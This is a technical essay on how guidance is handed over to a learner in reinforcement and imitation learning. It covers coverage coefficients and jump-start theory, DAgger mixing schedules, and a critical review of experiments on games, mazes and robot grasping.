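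With T = 3, there are eight possible action sequences, and only one opens the lock. A learner that has never seen a reward has no basis for preferring either action, so it picks at random and needs eight episodes on average to open the lock. It can't learn from partly correct sequences, because two right actions followed by a wrong one earn zero reward, the same as three wrong actions. Each extra step doubles the average number of episodes needed.

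The formal result is about ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally picks one at random. If all estimates start at zero, the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in T to come within 0.5 of the best possible reward.

This applies to undirected exploration. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) point out in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can solve the classic lock in polynomially many episodes if it tries a new action whenever it recognises a state. A 20-step lock with one dead-end state per step has only 78 state-action pairs to try. But if the states arrive as camera images and no image ever repeats, the learner can't recognise them, and the number of episodes needed becomes exponential again. Uchendu and colleagues also object that directed methods need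 uncertainty estimates, which in practice are hard to get from neural networks that process images.

### Opening the lock from the end

A guide helps even if it follows the correct path in only one episode out of four and goes wrong immediately in the others. With T = 20 and h = 19, the guide takes the first 19 steps and the learner takes the last. The learner earns a reward if the guide has reached the good state (probability 1/4) and the learner guesses correctly (probability 1/2), so the first reward takes eight episodes on average. At h = 18, the learner has to guess step 19 but already knows step 20, so it again needs about eight episodes. All 20 stages together take about 150 episodes, compared with a million for guessing all 20 steps without a guide.

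The number that matters here is the *coverage coefficient*, C. Write $d^{\,t}_{\text{opt}}(s)$ and $d^{\,t}_{\text{guide}}(s)$ for the probabilities that the optimal policy and the guide are in state s at step t. Then

$$C = \max_{s,t}\; \frac{d^{\,t}_{\text{opt}}(s)}{d^{\,t}_{\text{guide}}(s)}$$

The optimal policy is always in the good state and this guide is there a quarter of the time, so C = 4. Each stage takes about 2C episodes.

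A guide that acts at random reaches the last good state with probability $1/2^{19}$, so C is about 524,000. Working backwards with this guide would take about two million episodes, twice as many as guessing without a guide. For a guide that picks the right action 90% of the time, C is only 7.4 when T = 20 but about 34,000 when T = 100. A bound that is polynomial in C and T can therefore still grow exponentially with T, because C itself can.

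### The jump-start theorem

Uchendu and colleagues prove their general result for a simplified algorithm, which explores only at the step right after the guide stops:

1. The guide acts for the first h steps, starting with h = T − 1.
2. The learner chooses the action at step h + 1.
3. The policies from earlier stages take all the remaining steps and do not change.
4. After n/T episodes, the algorithm freezes the policy for step h + 1 and lowers h by one.

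Each stage is then a *contextual bandit*, a problem with a single decision and a single payoff, which here is the total reward from step h + 1 onwards. Any bandit algorithm with a known error rate can do the learning. One option is FALCON+, which chooses an action less often the further its estimated payoff lies below the best. With it, the final policy falls short of the optimal reward by at most an amount of order

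$$C\,\frac{T^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{n^{1/2}}$$

where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and n the total number of episodes. For S it is enough to count the most states the guide visits at any one step.

The factor $T^{5/2}$ in the bound comes from adding up the average shortfalls of T stages. Each stage has n/T episodes and a payoff of up to T, so its average shortfall is of order $T\sqrt{SA^2/(n/T)}$, which equals $T^{3/2}S^{1/2}A/n^{1/2}$. With ε-greedy, the bound is still polynomial but shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/n^{1/3}$.

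The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the number of episodes needed grows. Doubling C quadruples it, and doubling T multiplies it by 32. On the 20-step lock with C = 4, the formula gives about 1.6 billion episodes for a shortfall of 0.5 (ignoring constants), far more than the million that guessing needs. The formula's count falls below the count for guessing when the lock has about 35 steps.

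### Why the proof works backwards

The proof uses an identity from Kakade and Langford's work on conservative policy iteration. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected remaining reward after action a in state s at step t if the learner takes every later step. Then the learner's total shortfall is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{opt}}}\left[Q_t(s,\pi^{\text{opt}}(s)) - Q_t(s,\hat\pi(s))\right]$$

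Each term is the loss from the learner's action at one step, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The bandit stage bounds the average of this loss over the states that the guide visits. The loss is never negative because it is measured against the best action in each state, so its average over the optimal policy's states is at most C times its average over the guide's states. Summing these bounds over all steps completes the proof.

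Training backwards gives the payoffs that the identity requires. When the learner chooses its action at step h + 1, the policies that finish the episode are the same ones that will finish it after training. If the learner started with the first step, the payoff would depend on an untrained policy at every later step.

The method is older than jump-starting. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) starts from a "base distribution" for each step, an estimate of how often a good policy visits each state at that time. The algorithm chooses the policy for the last step first and works back to the first step. In one experiment, the base distribution came from an existing controller for a simulated two-legged robot that swings along a bar, so the controller was effectively a guide. The new policy had a 31% lower cost per step than the controller.

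Their guarantee handles poor coverage differently. They average the reward over the episode, so that the value V lies between 0 and 1. If each stage comes within η of the best available choice, then for any reference policy in the class

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - T\eta - T\,d_{\text{var}}$$

where $d_{\text{var}}$ is the average distance per step between the base distribution and the reference policy's state distribution. Suppose a guide never visits one state that the optimal policy enters in 1% of episodes, at a single step, and matches it otherwise. C is infinite, but the penalty here is only about 0.02. For the lock guide with C = 4, on the other hand, the penalty is about 28, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The additive bound suits a guide that is nearly right everywhere, and the jump-start bound suits one that is often wrong but reaches every important state some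 of the time.

### What the guide must do

The coverage coefficient C depends on the states the guide visits, so a guide can have good coverage even if it chooses bad actions in those states. For example, a guide that takes the first 19 actions of the lock correctly but always gets the last one wrong never earns a reward. It still has C = 1, and the learner needs only about 40 episodes. Theory for learning from recorded data usually also requires the guide to take the optimal policy's actions, which this guide never does at the last step.

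A guide that stands still in a maze never visits the later states on the optimal route, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. It updates the policy for every step after h, usually in one network, and lowers h by several steps at a time. Standard jump-starting lowers h only after the learner passes a performance check, but the proof uses a fixed number of episodes per stage, so the theorem covers a fixed schedule rather than the standard one. Uchendu and colleagues expect the practical version to work even when the guide covers only some of the important states, but they leave the proof to future work.

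The guarantee that the loss in each state is non-negative also requires that the learner can choose the best action in every state separately. A table can do this, but a small network that treats several states alike may not be able to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study a condition called policy completeness, which requires the policy class to contain the best response to whichever of its policies finishes the episode, so containing the optimal policy is not enough.

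They show this with a two-step task. On the training states, the two candidate actions at step two differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so training on a finite sample often selects the wrong one. After that mistake, the wrong action at step one seems to earn 3/4 and the right one 1/4. The final policy loses slightly more than 1 in reward, even though coverage is good and the class contains the optimal policy. The task relies on training from a state that no policy can reach from the start, which is impossible with a guide. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove a version in which policies from the learner's class could produce the training states. In that version, the backward method can need a number of episodes exponential in T, a result that *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also presents.

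A guide still supplies coverage that is hard to replace. In another of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' constructions, a distribution with very good coverage exists, but the learner has no access to it. Searching a policy class then takes a number of samples exponential in T, even with policy completeness and a simulator that can try any action in any state.

### States the guide never visited

As the guide horizon h shrinks, the learner has to start the late part of the task from states it reached itself, although it learned that part from states the guide reached. These two sets of states may differ, which makes the change of control a weak point.

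Suppose a robot crosses a yard in two moves. It first chooses a path or a shortcut, then walks ahead or steps down. On the path, walking ahead earns a reward of 0.6 and stepping down earns nothing. On the shortcut, stepping down earns 1, but walking ahead makes the robot fall. The guide always takes the path.

At h = 1, the learner makes only the second move, always from the path, and learns to walk ahead. It has no data from the shortcut, where its network will probably choose to walk ahead too. It never falls, and it performs as well as possible from the path. At h = 0, the learner makes both moves. If it picks its first move at random 10% of the time, it enters the shortcut in 5% of episodes, and because its second move is frozen, it falls every time. It therefore learns to avoid the shortcut and gets only 0.6.

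The practical algorithm would do better, since it keeps updating the second move and can learn from the falls that it should step down. But a performance gate would not have prevented the first falls, because it measured the learner only from the path.

In this example C is infinite, because the optimal policy takes the shortcut. If the reward for the shortcut is lowered from 1 to 0.5, the optimal policy takes the path, C is 1, and the theorem guarantees a good final policy. The robot still falls in 5% of the episodes at h = 0 while it explores. Like DAgger's theorem, this one has no term for harm during training.

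Ross and Bagnell's forward training avoids the mismatch, because if the learner took the shortcut, it would train its second move from where the shortcut led. But it needs an expert to label the actions, because the learner can't yet finish the task, so an early action can't be evaluated by its eventual reward. Backward training allows actions to be evaluated by their results, but the learner has to train on states the guide reaches.

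*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) proves that training a learner only in states its guide reaches can cause lasting failure. In one of the paper's examples, the learner's features cannot distinguish the two actions at the first decision, so it can only choose at random. The reference policy, which acts as the guide, always goes to the same next state. The learner therefore gets no training in the other state, which it reaches half the time after training. Its training error can go to zero while its performance stays well below the reference policy's.

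Letting the learner act first removes this failure. In Chang and colleagues' algorithm, the learner acts up to a chosen step, and then either the guide or the learner, chosen at random, finishes the episode. This reverses the order used in jump-starting, and it helps only if the guide can act sensibly from the states the learner reaches.

Bagnell and colleagues suggest another repair: running the backward algorithm again with the learned policy's own states as the new base distribution. This never lowers performance. It reduced the total number of steps to the goal from 55 to 48 in one of three small mazes and changed nothing in the other two. It would not help in the yard if the learner had settled on the path, because the learner's own states would also exclude the shortcut.

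### Lowering h in stages or drawing it at random

Lowering h also changes the states in which the learner takes over. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, note that during a rocket's descent, the states at two different guide horizons may not overlap at all. An algorithm that stores old episodes can reduce the effect of this change, but one that learns only from fresh episodes may lose what it has learned.

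Drawing h at random from a fixed range avoids these jumps, but training still doesn't match deployment. If h is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 90, the learner controls only one full episode in 91 on average. Like Yu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues therefore gradually lower the top of the range to zero. When the range shrinks from 0–90 to 0–80, no takeover state becomes more than about 1.12 times as common, whereas the ratio can be infinite when a single value of h drops from 90 to 80.

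This is a good reason to expect smoother training, but it doesn't prove that the random schedule needs fewer episodes. Jiang and colleagues rely on a general result that the error of policy-gradient learning grows with the mismatch between training and deployment states. The random schedule also gives the learner some complete episodes from the start, when it is least competent.

### How long each stage should last and how far h should drop

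The jump-start theorem says a little about timing. Uchendu and colleagues extend it to a coverage coefficient C(h) that varies from step to step. With FALCON+ and $n_h$ episodes at guide horizon h, the bound is then proportional to

$$\sum_{h=0}^{T-1} \frac{C(h)\,(T-h)}{\sqrt{n_h}}$$

For a fixed total number of episodes, this sum is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $[C(h)(T-h)]^{2/3}$. The schedule should therefore use more episodes where the guide's coverage is poor and where many steps remain. For T = 20 and constant C, the last stage of training should get about seven times as many episodes as the first. This allocation lowers the bound by only about 6% compared with equal stages, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer one timetable to another unless coverage is very uneven.

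*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) gives a sharper comparison of how many steps to add at once. The learner can start at any step from a given distribution of states, without a guide to bring it there. Li assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy but does not assume policy completeness. Under these conditions, working back one step at a time can multiply the error at every step.

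Li's algorithm instead learns blocks of L steps. Within a block it tries random sequences of actions, which costs a factor of $A^L$, but errors multiply only at the boundaries between blocks. The main factor in the number of episodes is

$$A^L\, C_{\text{push}}^{\,2(T/L-1)}$$

Here $C_{\text{push}}$ is a stricter coverage coefficient that compares the starting distribution with the states that any action could lead to from any state, including those the optimal policy would not visit. For T = 100, A = 2 and $C_{\text{push}}$ = 2, the factor is $2^{199}$ with single steps, $2^{100}$ with the whole episode as one block, and $2^{28}$, or about 270 million, with blocks of ten steps. Li shows that blocks of about √T steps give an exponent proportional to √T, whereas the one-step method can need a number of episodes exponential in T.

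Among these results, Li's comes closest to ranking one shrinking schedule above another, and it supports moderately large drops in h. It covers only fixed block lengths, not performance gates or random draws. In training, a block of ten also means ten random actions in a row, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Li obtained the results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro and only sketches the lower-bound proofs, but the argument for the block algorithm is short enough to check by hand.

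The upper bound also applies to a guide if the states it visits provide the required coverage. Few good guides would qualify, because a guide that keeps to a sensible route does not visit every state that a bad action could lead to. Li also proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in √T in the worst case, but the worst case in the proof includes starting states that no policy can reach from the ordinary start. The proof therefore does not establish the same limit for guides, which have to reach every state by acting.

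## Experiments that vary the mixing coefficient

The bounds on β describe worst cases, so they give little idea of how much the schedule matters in twenty rounds on an ordinary task. Experiments can measure this, but few vary β while holding everything else fixed. Most DAgger papers use one schedule and compare the result with a different method.

### The tests of 2011

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human expert steered with a joystick. A linear controller learned to predict the steering from the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and made five predictions a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then puts it back in the middle. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The expert drove in the first round and only supplied labels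 after that.

After five rounds the DAgger learner almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Copying more of the expert's own laps brought no improvement, because those laps were all very similar. A learner trained with SMILe, the older method that mixes policies, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. These figures measure how well each learner drove at a given stage of training, not the total number of falls during training. From round two on, the DAgger learner drove every training lap by itself.

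The comparison of DAgger with SMILe changes too many things at once to show much about β. DAgger withdrew the expert quickly, whereas SMILe's expert, with α = 0.1, was still taking about 14% of the steps in round 20. This difference may explain part of DAgger's lead, but Ross and colleagues attribute some of SMILe's falls to its random choice among policies.

The handwriting test used about 6,600 words. The learner read each word from left to right, using its guess for each letter as an input for the next. Treating every letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter always given as input raised this to 83.6%. DAgger reached 85.5%, making about one-ninth fewer errors than that method.

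SEARN, another method that mixes policies, did about as well as DAgger here when it replaced its whole mixture with the newest policy each round (α = 1), but significantly worse with α = 0.1. Ross and colleagues explain that a sudden change of policy does little damage on this task because an earlier guess changes only a small part of the next input. In the Mario game, where each action determines what the player sees next, SEARN with α = 1 was unstable. DAgger worked well on Mario even when the expert acted only in round one, which is an equally abrupt change. This is probably because DAgger trains on the data from all earlier rounds, which would make withdrawing the expert abruptly much less risky.

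### Mario and the bound

Ross and colleagues varied DAgger's β in only one of their three tests, Super Mario Bros. Five times a second, the learner chose which of four buttons to press on randomly generated stages with a 60-second time limit. The score was the average distance Mario travelled per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. Each round added 5,000 labelled states. They tried letting the expert act only in the first round, and also tried $\beta_i = p^{\,i-1}$ for values of p from 0.1 to 0.9.

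The best result was 3030, with p = 0.5. Using the expert only in round one gave 2980. With p = 0.9, the learner learned much more slowly and was still improving when training stopped.

The slow result for p = 0.9 agrees with the penalties in DAgger's bound, but the top two results are in the opposite order from what the penalties suggest. This order is still consistent with the bound, which only limits how bad a result can be.

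Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert helped by freeing a stuck Mario, which made the data more varied. This is plausible because a stage takes about 150 steps to complete, but a stuck Mario can use up the full 60 seconds, or 300 steps. If he gets stuck after 50 steps, five-sixths of the data from that attempt show the same obstacle. With p = 0.5, β is still about 0.06 in round five, so the expert acts about once every three seconds.

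The explanation is still a guess, though. One could test it by ending each attempt as soon as Mario stops moving, which would remove the repeated states without any help from the expert. If the explanation is right, the advantage of p = 0.5 should shrink.

The advantage may also be due to chance. A gap of 50 is a little over 1% of the length of a stage. Ross and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals for the average distances but report no test of this particular difference. They also picked p = 0.5 as the best of nine values, whereas the alternative was a single schedule. Suppose that all ten schedules were equally good and that each measured average had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 34, which is less than 1% of the length of a stage. The best of the nine would then beat the tenth by about 50 on average.

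The p = 0.5 and immediate-withdrawal schedules are also very similar. Over 20 rounds, the expert takes about 10% of the steps with p = 0.5 and 5% with immediate withdrawal. The slow learning at p = 0.9, where the expert takes 44% of the steps, is better evidence than the order of the top two schedules. Ross and colleagues write that immediate withdrawal often performs best in practice.

### Constant or falling β

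Several later projects kept β constant instead of decaying it. *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts* (2022) did so for simplicity, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. It reports results for β = 0 and β = 0.3. Trials with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 added little to the overall findings, which suggests that moderate changes in a constant β did not matter much on those tasks.

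*DART* (2017) used DAgger as a baseline on simulated walking and running robots, tried several values of the mixing parameter and found that 0.5 worked best. If this parameter is a constant β, the expert acted on half the steps throughout training. If it is the p of Ross and colleagues, the expert's share halved with each iteration, the same schedule that performed best in Mario. These are very different training runs, so the result is hard to use.

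A more direct comparison comes from *IALE* (2020), which trained a policy to decide which images a human should label next. Six existing selection rules served as experts, and at each step the policy learned from whichever rule did best. One version kept β at 0.5 for all 100 training episodes, and the other used $\beta = 0.9^{\,k}$ in episode k. The constant version did slightly better when the policy was used on a new set of images. *IALE* attributes this to the falling schedule relying on the learner too soon and so training on too few good states.

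However, the expert also acts less overall with the falling schedule, taking about 9% of the steps over 100 episodes, against 50% with the constant one. The result could mean that steady help beats early help, or just that more help beats less. Testing a constant β of 0.09 would have separated the two explanations. *EAPO* (2025) ran such a control in language-model training, and a falling rate of expert consultation beat a constant rate with the same total.

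*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) compares four schedules on a small steering problem. The teacher supplies training targets and does not seem to act. Each schedule sets the fraction of targets that come from the teacher, and the rest come from the student. A constant half-and-half mixture came closest to the success rate of an exact numerical solution, with a gap of about 0.2 percentage points over 20,000 test states. Teacher-only targets gave the largest gap in success rate, although they matched the numerical costs best. A falling teacher fraction and student-only targets were in between, and the differences were small overall. Because the fraction does not decide who acts, the experiment gives little evidence about which states a learner should visit.

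None of these comparisons gives a strong reason to prefer a falling β to a moderate constant one, even though a constant β of 0.3 or 0.5 never meets the condition of DAgger's theorem. A constant β may do well because the learner still visits many of its own states between the expert's actions, and the expert labels them all. I expect constant schedules to do worse on tasks where problems develop only after the learner has acted unassisted for a long time.

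### Changing β within an episode

In ordinary DAgger, β is the same at every step of an episode. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient-VLN*, let it rise as the episode goes on. Their learner is a pretrained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which they train to follow written directions through simulated indoor spaces. The guide is an oracle that knows the way. At step t the oracle acts with probability

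$$\beta_t = 1 - 0.6^{\,t/L}$$

where L is the length of the reference path. The learner always takes the first step. By the time it has taken as many steps as the reference path needs, β is 0.4, and after three times as many it is 0.78. On a path of 50 steps, the learner acts alone for the first 12 steps in about half the episodes.

This is the reverse of a jump-start, where the guide goes first. Zheng and colleagues argue that the learner should explore early because early mistakes change everything that follows, while mistakes near the end have little effect. They report that the rising β gave a higher success rate and more direct routes than the best constant β, and that training episodes were noticeably shorter. The finished system reached success rates of 73.2% and 75.6% on two standard benchmarks, but it also included other changes to training and more data, so those figures do not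 measure the schedule's effect.

The argument about late mistakes is only partly convincing. One wrong decision at the end can ruin an episode, since the agent succeeds only if it stops close enough to the target, but the shorter episodes suggest another explanation. A lost learner takes more steps than the reference path needs, and the longer it wanders, the more often the oracle acts. The oracle therefore helps mainly in episodes that have gone wrong, much as the expert in Mario may have helped by freeing a stuck player.

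Zheng and colleagues collected their corrective data in a single pass of 30,000 episodes from one early version of the learner. Their comparison addresses where in an episode the oracle should act, but not how quickly β should fall from round to round.

*TILDE* (2026) trains a robot policy from a large pretrained one without using a mixing coefficient. In some episodes the student acts and the teacher only supplies the right actions, while in others the teacher carries out a recovery. The recoveries add states that come after a correction, which a student acting alone would not reach until it had learned to correct itself. They serve a similar purpose to occasional random expert actions, but are more deliberate.

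### Annealing a filter on the learner's actions

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four schedule shapes for a different kind of guidance. Their learner plays Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 22 achievements, the hardest of which is collecting a diamond. Code written by a language model sets the current goals, and a language model selects which of the game's 17 actions are relevant to each goal. A filter, which they call a pruner, then blocks the other actions. For the goal of mining iron, for example, it leaves the four movements and a general "do" action.

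A pruner differs from a guide that acts because the learner still makes every choice. There is no β, and the pruner supplies no labels. It affects which states the learner visits only by ruling out actions. If it wrongly blocks a useful action, the learner cannot try that action, whereas a learner under DAgger can take any action on its own steps.

The schedule controls ξ, the probability that the filter lets through an action it would otherwise block. At ξ = 0 the filter is strict, and at ξ = 1 it has no effect. The linear schedule raises ξ from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, and the exponential one raises it quickly at first and then more slowly. The two staged schedules start at ξ = 1, lower it to 0 by 40% of training, and raise it back to 1 by 80%. One changes ξ linearly within each stage, and the other follows a cosine curve.

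The cosine schedule did best on the hardest achievements and collected its first diamond after 3.7 million steps. The linear schedule was faster early on but levelled off. The staged linear schedule kept up with the cosine one at first and fell behind later. Only the exponential schedule had not produced a diamond after 10 million steps, and Qi and colleagues conclude that it removed the guidance too early.

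They attribute the linear schedule's result to restricting exploration too soon, but in their own formula a rising ξ loosens the restrictions. The comparison also confounds the shape of a schedule with its timing. The linear schedule filters hardest at the start, while the staged ones filter hardest at 40% of training. Timing is the more likely cause of the difference, because the average amount of filtering is similar: the linear schedule blocks 50% of irrelevant actions and the staged schedules block 40%. Comparing the two staged schedules is a fairer test of smoothness, but the gap between them rests on averages over only five training runs.

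A separate comparison gives clearer evidence for eventually removing the filter. The scores below, in per cent, combine the success rates for all 22 achievements.

| Filter | After 5 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 ± 1.3 | 40.0 ± 2.1 |
| Always strict | 34.2 ± 1.7 | 38.5 ± 1.9 |
| Staged, cosine | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 43.9 ± 2.6 |

A permanently strict filter helped in the first half, but by the end it was no better than no filter and possibly worse. With the staged filter, the learner kept the early gain and continued to improve. Guidance that is useful at first can hold a learner back later, at least when it comes from a general-purpose language model that is sometimes wrong about the game.

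### Schedules in current use

The open-source Python library "imitation" offers a linear and an exponential schedule for β. The default is linear and lowers β from 1 to 0 over 15 rounds. Software defaults show what people run when they have no reason to choose otherwise, but they are not evidence that a schedule works better than the alternatives.

| Schedule | β in round 5 | β in round 10 | β in round 20 | Expert's share of 20 rounds |
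|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert acts in round one only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| β halves each round | 0.06 | 0.002 | almost 0 | 10% |
| β falls by a tenth each round | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 44% |
| Default in imitation | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0 | 40% |

For the first ten rounds, the default schedule stays close to the one that led to slow learning in Mario, although it then gives the learner full control. The schedule is defined in rounds, but the user sets the length of training in steps. A round lasts at least 500 steps, so a run of 2,000 steps ends after four rounds at most. By then β has only fallen to 0.8, and the learner has never controlled more than about a fifth of the steps.

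RLinf, a framework for training robot policies, uses slower schedules. According to RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies*, β starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 at each update, or by 0.98 in an example with a small network. An optional setting keeps β from falling below a minimum, which is 0.05 by default. At a factor of 0.99, β takes about 300 updates to reach 0.05. That minimum is too high for DAgger's theorem to give a useful guarantee for tasks longer than 20 steps.

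One RLinf example trains π0, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, its success rate rose from 60% to 93% in 17 hours, close to the expert's 95%. The small network's success rate at picking up a cube rose from 0% to 100%. RLinf tests the learner without the expert, so these are the learner's own scores. But it reports only one schedule for each task, and a faster or slower one might have done just as well.

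Another RLinf option keeps only successful episodes. When β is low, an early learner fails often, so the filter discards many of the states that DAgger is meant to label. A higher β lets the expert rescue more episodes, which keeps more of the learner's mistakes in the dataset along with the expert's corrections. A slow decay of β may therefore help more with this option than in the original algorithm.

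Research projects vary just as widely in where β ends up:

- *Progressive Reinforcement Learning with Distillation for Multi-Skilled Motion Control* (2018) lowers it to nearly zero over 10,000 updates.
- *Learning Neural Parsers with Deterministic Differentiable Imitation Learning* (2018) goes from 1 to 0.5 over 100 passes and stops there.
- *DAgger Diffusion Navigation* (2025) sets a fixed probability of expert intervention and runs several rounds with it.
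- *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) starts at 0.998 and decays exponentially, for up to 30,000 passes.

The word "round" also means different things in different projects. In the Mario test, a round was at least 16 complete attempts at a stage. In *Humanoid Horizon*, each round takes a single step in each of 558 parallel simulations, so β keeps falling during an episode. The same decay factor can therefore produce a very different handover in another project.

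## Experiments that vary the guide horizon

The experimental evidence on the guide horizon h is better than the evidence on β, because Uchendu and colleagues tested the performance-gated and random schedules on the same tasks. Two earlier methods had already varied the point at which the learner takes over.

### Forerunners

Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a simulated robot to find a goal in a grid of office rooms, guided by a policy it had learned for a different goal. In every episode, β starts at 1 and falls by 5% after each step. The old policy therefore chooses the action in about 20 of the first 100 steps, and half of those fall within the first 14. It acts mostly at the start, as in a jump-start, but the handover is gradual. Because β resets each episode, the old policy keeps guiding the robot throughout training.

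The robot earned a reward of 1 at the goal, discounted by 5% for each step taken. When the old policy's goal was in the same room as the new goal, the average reward rose to about 0.2 within 400 episodes, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 31 steps every time. With old policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch. These averages come from training episodes in which the old policy was still acting, so its detours may explain part of the poor result. Fernández and Veloso used the same averages to choose among several stored policies, since a helpful one stood out after about 25 episodes.

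Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a recording of one successful run of the video game instead of a guide policy. Random play earns a reward in this game about once in half a million steps. At first, the learner started each episode from a saved state near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on, the starting point moved back, until the learner was playing the whole game. It eventually scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration. Salimans and Chen also tried moving the starting point on a preset schedule, and found that adjusting it to the learner's performance was crucial on hard games like this one.

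The result came from a single training run on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, so nobody knows how reliably the method reproduces it. The trained policy's average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 at each frame. The learner had practised mostly in states close to one recording, which probably explains much of this drop. The method also worked much worse on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

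Resetting to a saved state is easy in a game but usually impossible on a physical robot. A jump-start guide doesn't need a saved state, because it acts from the start of the episode until the learner takes over. Uchendu and colleagues argue that this also makes learning more robust, because the guide reaches slightly different states each time.

### Mazes and robot hands

Uchendu and colleagues ran most of their tests on D4RL, a public benchmark that supplies recorded data along with simulated tasks. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot walks to a goal. In the hand tasks, a robotic hand turns a pen, opens a door or moves an object. The researchers first trained a policy on the recorded data with an algorithm called implicit Q-learning, then used this policy as the guide. A new learner trained for a million steps in the environment with the guide's help. In the runs without a guide, the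 pre-trained policy continued training for a million steps.

The scores below run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. They are averages over 20 training runs, with standard deviations. The full dataset has a million recorded steps for a maze and 100,000 for a hand task.

| Task and number of recorded steps | No guide | Gated h | Random h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 100,000 | 32.8 ± 32.6 | 86.7 ± 3.7 | 56.2 ± 28.8 |
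| Medium maze, 1,000,000 | 92.8 ± 2.7 | 91.1 ± 3.9 | 87.8 ± 4.2 |
| Large maze, 100,000 | 2.6 ± 8.2 | 36.3 ± 16.4 | 17.7 ± 13.4 |
| Pen, 10,000 | 38.4 ± 11.2 | 44.3 ± 6.2 | 52.1 ± 3.3 |
| Door, 10,000 | 10.6 ± 14.1 | 4.3 ± 8.4 | 22.3 ± 11.6 |
| Door, 100,000 | 50.2 ± 2.5 | 28.5 ± 19.5 | 24.3 ± 11.5 |

(The mazes in the table are the "play" versions, with a fixed set of starting points and goals.)

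The guide made a large difference in the medium maze with a tenth of the data, but none with the full dataset. This makes sense if exploration is the bottleneck, because a policy pre-trained on the full dataset already reaches the goal most of the time. After pre-training on only 1,000 recorded steps, every version scored zero in the medium and large mazes, presumably because the guide never reached useful states.

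On the door task with the full dataset, the gated jump-started learner scored 28.5, well below the 50.2 of the policy that just continued training. One reason is that the jump-started learner began with fresh networks, which discarded what pre-training had learned. When Uchendu and colleagues instead copied the guide's networks into the learner, the gated score rose to 38.7. The remaining gap may come from the time the learner spent practising only the end of the task while the guide did the rest.

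### How much of the gain comes from the guide?

The choice between fresh and copied networks matters for the mazes too. Averaging the published scores over all six mazes gives:

| Learner | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied networks, no guide | 14.8 | 26.5 | 77.7 |
| Copied networks, gated h | 14.0 | 24.9 | 80.5 |
| Copied networks, random h | 13.2 | 23.3 | 72.4 |
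| Fresh networks, gated h | 29.6 | 69.0 | 83.6 |
| Fresh networks, random h | 16.8 | 56.3 | 77.6 |

The large gains at 100,000 steps appeared only when the learner started with fresh networks, and the guide added almost nothing when the networks were copied. Uchendu and colleagues observe that fresh networks usually do better when the dataset is poor, and copied ones when it is dense and of high quality. This is probably because networks trained on sparse data contain bad estimates that are slow to correct.

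The comparison lacks a fresh learner without a guide. Such a learner would have trouble finding the goal, but it could still learn from the recordings, which supplied a quarter of the samples in each update. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the jump from 26.5 to 69.0 is due to the guide and how much to the fresh start. The comparison between gated and random schedules does not have this problem, since both learners started the same way.

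### Grasping

In the grasping tests, a simulated arm with a camera picked objects out of bins. The guide was a policy trained by behavioural cloning on successful demonstrations, and the learner used QT-Opt, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for robots that work from images. The version without a guide could also learn from the demonstrations, but the jump-started learner never saw them. Each success rate is an average over three training runs.

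| Task and demonstrations | Clone alone | No guide | Gated h | Random h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, 20 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Any object, 200 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One chosen object, 20 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| One chosen object, 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

With 20 demonstrations, the guide raised the success rate for picking up any object from 0% to 91%. With 200, the learner did just as well without the guide. Picking up one chosen object is harder, and the guide helped with that task at every dataset size.

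The guide didn't need to be good at the task. A clone that succeeded 5% of the time produced a learner that succeeded 54% of the time. This fits the coverage theorem, which only requires a guide to reach the right states. A guide trained to pick up any object also helped a learner that had to pick up a particular one, although the guide grasped the right object only about 5% of the time, by chance.

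### Does the order matter?

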